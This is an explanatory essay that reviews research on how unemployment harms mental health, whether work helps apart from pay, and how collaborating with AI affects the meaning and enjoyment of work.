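### What happens to people who lose their jobs?

Unemployed people have worse mental health than people with jobs. In *Unemployment impairs mental health*, Paul and Moser (2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed people over time. On average, unemployed people were 0.51 standard deviations more distressed, and 34% of them had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs.

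Some of this gap arises because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose a job and slower to find another, but Paul and Moser found that these effects were weak. Studies that followed people over time also indicated that unemployment causes distress, as did natural experiments such as factory closures, in which people lose their jobs regardless of their mental health.

Unemployment distressed blue-collar workers more than white-collar workers, the opposite of what one might expect if people missed work mainly because it exercised their minds. But blue-collar workers may have smaller savings, and the harm was greater in countries with weak protection for the unemployed, so lack of money probably explains part of the difference.

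Paul and colleagues tried to separate the effects of money from those of Jahoda's five benefits. They combined studies that measured these benefits and mental health, then estimated how strongly each of the six was linked to mental health when the others stayed the same. Money had the strongest link (0.20), followed by shared purpose (0.16), time structure (0.15) and status (0.13). Contact (0.05) and activity (0.03) added very little. Together, the six explained 19% of the differences in people's mental health. But depression can itself make people feel useless and lose their daily routine, so these links don't show how much each benefit protects mental health.

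### Work or the same money

An experiment can separate the effects of work from those of pay by giving some people a job and others the same money for doing almost nothing. Hussam and colleagues did this for eight weeks with 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh, where they had no legal right to work.

One group worked about three days a week. Four times each working day, they walked around their part of the camp and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in total. They earned 150 taka a day, or about 450 taka ($5.30) a week. A second group received 450 taka a week just for answering a weekly survey, and a control group received 50 taka for answering the survey.

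The researchers combined seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the control group, the job raised the index by 0.21 units. The money alone raised it by 0.06, a difference that could have been due to chance. Workers' depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations, and they also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

The workers seemed to know that the job was good for them. At the end, 69% were willing to work another week without pay. Of these, 77% would do so even if they could instead earn 200 taka for an easier activity. So a little over half of the workers preferred unpaid work to being paid for doing less, although they were very poor.

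The best evidence that work is good for people apart from its pay comes from this job, which took hardly any skill or thought. The results don't fit Jahoda's list very well either. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the social side of the job or its benefit to the community explained the gains, and the workers spent the rest of their time much as the other participants did. The clearest change was that they felt more valuable to their families. The experiment wasn't designed to test these explanations separately, so none of them is certain.

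Harvard Kennedy School's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a summary of the experiment, reports that men became less depressed with a job but slightly more depressed with money alone, while women became moderately less depressed with either. Perhaps the men felt they ought to be earning a living, and unearned money reminded them that they weren't.

The refugees also had very little else to do. They spent about eight waking hours a day on things such as napping or sitting idle, and 78% of them screened positive for depression at the start. Two and a half hours of activity a day might help them much more than it would help someone with a garden, a library card and friends to visit. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their figures to other places and kinds of job.

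### Back to Marienthal

From 2020 to 2024, the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone in the municipality that includes Marienthal who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*) helped design the programme so that they could measure its effects. They put the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one member of each pair to start four months before the other.

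Some participants found subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most worked for a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents or planned a bicycle trail. Participants could propose their own projects. Taking a job was voluntary, but nobody who was offered one after the training refused it.

In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, the researchers asked both groups about pay and Jahoda's five benefits. The table shows their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

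| | Early group | Group still waiting | Chance of a gain this large if the programme had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from money worries | 64.1 | 44.2 | 0.3% |
| Recognition | 75.3 | 61.5 | 2.9% |
| Activity | 66.7 | 55.5 | 5.7% |
| Social contact | 65.4 | 56.9 | 12.3% |
| Shared purpose | 61.6 | 55.3 | 15.7% |
| Time structure | 72.1 | 67.0 | 17.3% |

The early group had higher scores on all six measures, but only the gains in money and recognition were clearly more than chance. It also reported greater wellbeing. The researchers found no significant effect on anxiety, depression or how people rated their social status.

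Only about 21 people in each group answered these questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile reduction in depression. The people still waiting knew they would have a job within a couple of months, which may have already cheered them up. When Kasy and Lehner compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns, who had no such prospect, they found somewhat larger gains in wellbeing and status, and most of the programme's benefits were still there a year later. But only about a third of the people they approached in those towns answered the survey.

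Kasy and Lehner's results can't show how much of the benefit came from the work itself. Members of the early group had an average of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting, and nobody received the extra money without a job. The programme does show that people who have been out of work for years will often willingly take a job designed around what they can do.

### How much work is enough?

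If AI reduces the amount of work that needs doing, people could share what is left. Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, in *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), asked how few hours a person could work and still get the psychological benefit of having a job. They used a British survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between 2009 and 2018, with about 85,000 participants in all. They compared each person's mental health when they had a job and when they did not, allowing for household income and physical health.

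Unemployed men who started working up to eight hours a week improved by 1.11 points on a 36-point mental health scale, and those who started working 36 to 40 hours improved by 1.78 points. For women, the gains were 0.93 and 1.16 points. So one day's work a week brought well over half the benefit of a full-time job. Among people who already had jobs, the researchers found no number of hours that was best for mental health.

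There were exceptions. Men who had been neither working nor looking for work, for instance because of illness, showed no clear improvement in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours a week. Women's life satisfaction did not clearly rise until they worked 20 to 24 hours. The estimates for very short hours are imprecise, and people who take a one-day-a-week job may do so because it suits them. Someone whose employer cuts her from five days to one might feel differently, even if her income stayed the same.

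Still, the results suggest that a society with much less work to do could keep many of the benefits of employment by giving each person a little work. Becoming excellent at a job would be harder with so few hours. A surgeon who operates one day a week may have a routine, colleagues and a purpose, but she will probably not become as good as one who operates four days a week. But she would have time to become good at something else.

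### Is it the lack of work or the stigma?

Unemployed people may suffer partly because others look down on them. In a society that expects every healthy adult to have a job, someone without one can feel like a failure even if her days are full. If nobody expected her to work, she might be fine.

Retirement can help test this, because retired people don't work either but aren't blamed for it. Paul and colleagues compared unemployed and retired people with people in work. The table shows how much less of each benefit the two groups reported than workers did, in standard deviations.

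| | Unemployed people | Retired people |
|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Shared purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |

Retired people lacked contact and activity even more than unemployed people did, though age and illness probably explain some of this. But retired people had nearly as much status as people in work. So not working seems to commonly reduce contact and activity, but it reduces status mainly when other people think you should be working.

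German evidence suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from the loss of status. In 2014, the economists Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb reported that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired. Their days probably changed little, since they had no job before or after, but they could now call themselves retired. People who went straight from a job into retirement were on average about as satisfied as before, even though they had lost whatever their job provided.

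The contentment of retired people doesn't show that a 25-year-old would be content never to work, because retired people have usually worked for decades, have a pension and have friends their age who are also free during the day. In the refugee camps, hardly anyone had a job and formal work was illegal, so people had little reason to be ashamed of not working. A job still did them good, so stigma is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

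Paul and colleagues also found that, compared with people in work, students had slightly less of Jahoda's benefits and homemakers did not differ significantly. They suggest that these ways of life resemble employment or remain connected to it, since education prepares people for jobs and many parents at home are on leave from one. That may be partly true, but the results could also mean that studying and raising children are good substitutes for a job. Their explanation makes Jahoda's theory hard to refute. If people without jobs lack the five benefits, this counts as support for the theory, and if they don't, the benefits are still attributed to employment.

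Lottery winners provide a different test, because they can afford to work less. In 2017, Swedish researchers led by the economist David Cesarini found that winners earned less afterwards, but only by about 1% of the prize each year. Later work on Swedish winners found that those with large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for at least a decade. Most winners kept working, perhaps because they valued more than the pay, or because the prize was too small to live on. Their satisfaction shows that people can enjoy unearned money, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI will provide it, but it doesn't show what life would be like without a job.

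### The case against work

A person can be better off in a job than unemployed and still have a bad job. Gheaus and Herzog point out that work can damage people's health, leave them no time for their families or subject them to a bullying boss. It can be too repetitive to teach them any skill, or too exhausting for them to develop one in the evening. Some jobs make society worse, as some people in finance may have realised after the 2008 crash.

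The philosopher John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have pointed out that automation may take achievements away from workers, but Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that losing work could be good. He thinks work is bad for most people and getting worse. In his view, employers have power over their employees' lives, the rewards are shared unfairly, jobs have become less secure, and work takes over time that used to be free. People can rarely escape these problems by changing jobs, because they need the money and employers everywhere face the same competition. If machines could do the work and people still had an income, he argues, people could pursue most of the benefits of work in better ways.

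Studies of unemployment can't refute this, because they compare people in work with people who have lost it in a society that gives the jobless little money or respect. Danaher has in mind a society with different institutions. The finding that retired people do well without status from a job even supports his view. But a basic income alone can't do everything he hopes for, judging by the refugees whose wellbeing barely changed when they received money without work. They probably also needed somewhere to go and something to do.

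In Marienthal, unemployed people didn't start new clubs or read more books, but they had become poor almost overnight and had no example to follow. A society that had decades to prepare and shared the income from its machines might do much better. People already organise choirs, allotments and football leagues without being paid. It is less clear whether these could give nearly everyone enough purpose if AI could also do most of the useful work volunteers do now. Danaher himself recognises that automation will spread beyond the workplace.

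### When AI takes the interesting part

Many people will keep their jobs but do them with AI. In an interview with Big Think, Nyholm says that AI threatens the meaning of work if it takes over the tasks people find meaningful and leaves them the rest, and increases it if it does the opposite. His example of the threat is the man who sat opposite Lee Sedol and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. That man, Aja Huang, was a strong amateur player and one of AlphaGo's main developers, but he didn't need to be either to place the stones.

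Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, tested what happens when people have a job rather like Huang's. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned each student a way of sharing the work with ChatGPT.

- Some students let AI do everything from the idea to the editing. They could accept or reject its work, but the researchers told them not to contribute ideas.
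- Some students thought of the idea and wrote the outline without help, then let AI draft and edit the story.
- Some students worked together with AI at every stage.

In one experiment, students who left the ideas to AI and only accepted or rejected its work were the least satisfied. They saved no time compared with students who took a more active part. Readers also rated their stories lower than those of students who worked with AI throughout, after adjusting for how well each group had written alone.

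Students were happier when they kept the planning, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, keeping the planning also helped to keep the stories varied. The two findings may be related, because a person's own interests and experience matter most when choosing what to write about. Hosanagar and Ahn used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, so better AI would probably write better stories on its own, but people wouldn't necessarily be happier to approve them. Most people also dislike being told to keep their ideas to themselves, whether a machine or a colleague wrote the story.

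Copying an AI's answers seems to have a similar effect on professionals. According to Penn State, a study of about 270 people in human resources and other fields found that those who copied and pasted AI's answers could come to doubt their skills and find their work meaningless.

The effect may also spread to tasks that people still do themselves. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments in which 3,562 people did office tasks such as drafting emails and thinking of ideas. Some used AI for the first task and then did a different one alone, while others did both alone. AI improved people's work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. People who went from working with AI to working alone felt less intrinsic motivation (the wish to do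 something for its own sake) and more boredom, although they also felt more in control.

According to Fortune (2025), the researchers think AI makes people feel disconnected from their work because they are not fully in charge of the result. That fits the finding that people felt more in control once they worked alone. But they got bored when the AI was gone, so they may have found the second task slow and laborious after an easy first one. Liu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why people gave up on fractions. A short online experiment also can't show whether someone who switches between AI and solo work every day would get more bored over time or get used to it.

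### When AI takes the drudgery

AI can also make work more enjoyable. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop ideas for new products alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People with AI reported more enthusiasm and less frustration than those without it. The Middlebury students who could use AI to learn about topics such as gene editing also enjoyed their task more than those who couldn't.

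These people could use AI as they liked, whereas Hosanagar and Ahn told some students to leave all the ideas to it, which may explain much of the difference. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found their work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with AI, took part in the decisions and remained accountable for the results. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* also links working with AI to greater engagement, through confidence in one's own creativity and a sense that the work is meaningful. But people who already enjoy their work may also be more willing to try new ways of doing it, so this link doesn't show that AI made them more engaged.

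Most of these studies measure how people feel during a novel task or at one point in time. But the customer-support agents studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used AI's suggestions in their jobs for months. Customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often, which is a real improvement for someone who spends all day answering complaints.

However, an employer may not let workers keep the time that AI saves. A lawyer who used to review ten contracts a day, for example, may have to review thirty. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* notes that AI can free people from routine searching, summarising and formatting, but can also lead managers to expect more, monitor people more closely and compare their work with what AI produces.

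Routine work can also give people a rest. If AI answers all the simple questions at a call centre, the agents spend the whole day on difficult questions and angry callers. Each call may then require more skill, which gives agents more chance to excel, but eight hours of such calls could be exhausting.

People also disagree about what counts as drudgery. One novelist loves inventing plots and hates revising sentences, while another feels the reverse. Wendy liked planning essays, but Lily Brown struggled with it. An employer who decides for everyone which tasks to hand to AI will take away some people's favorite part of the job while sparing others their least favorite. Workers who can choose are more likely to keep the tasks they enjoy, unless they have to work so fast that they delegate those too.
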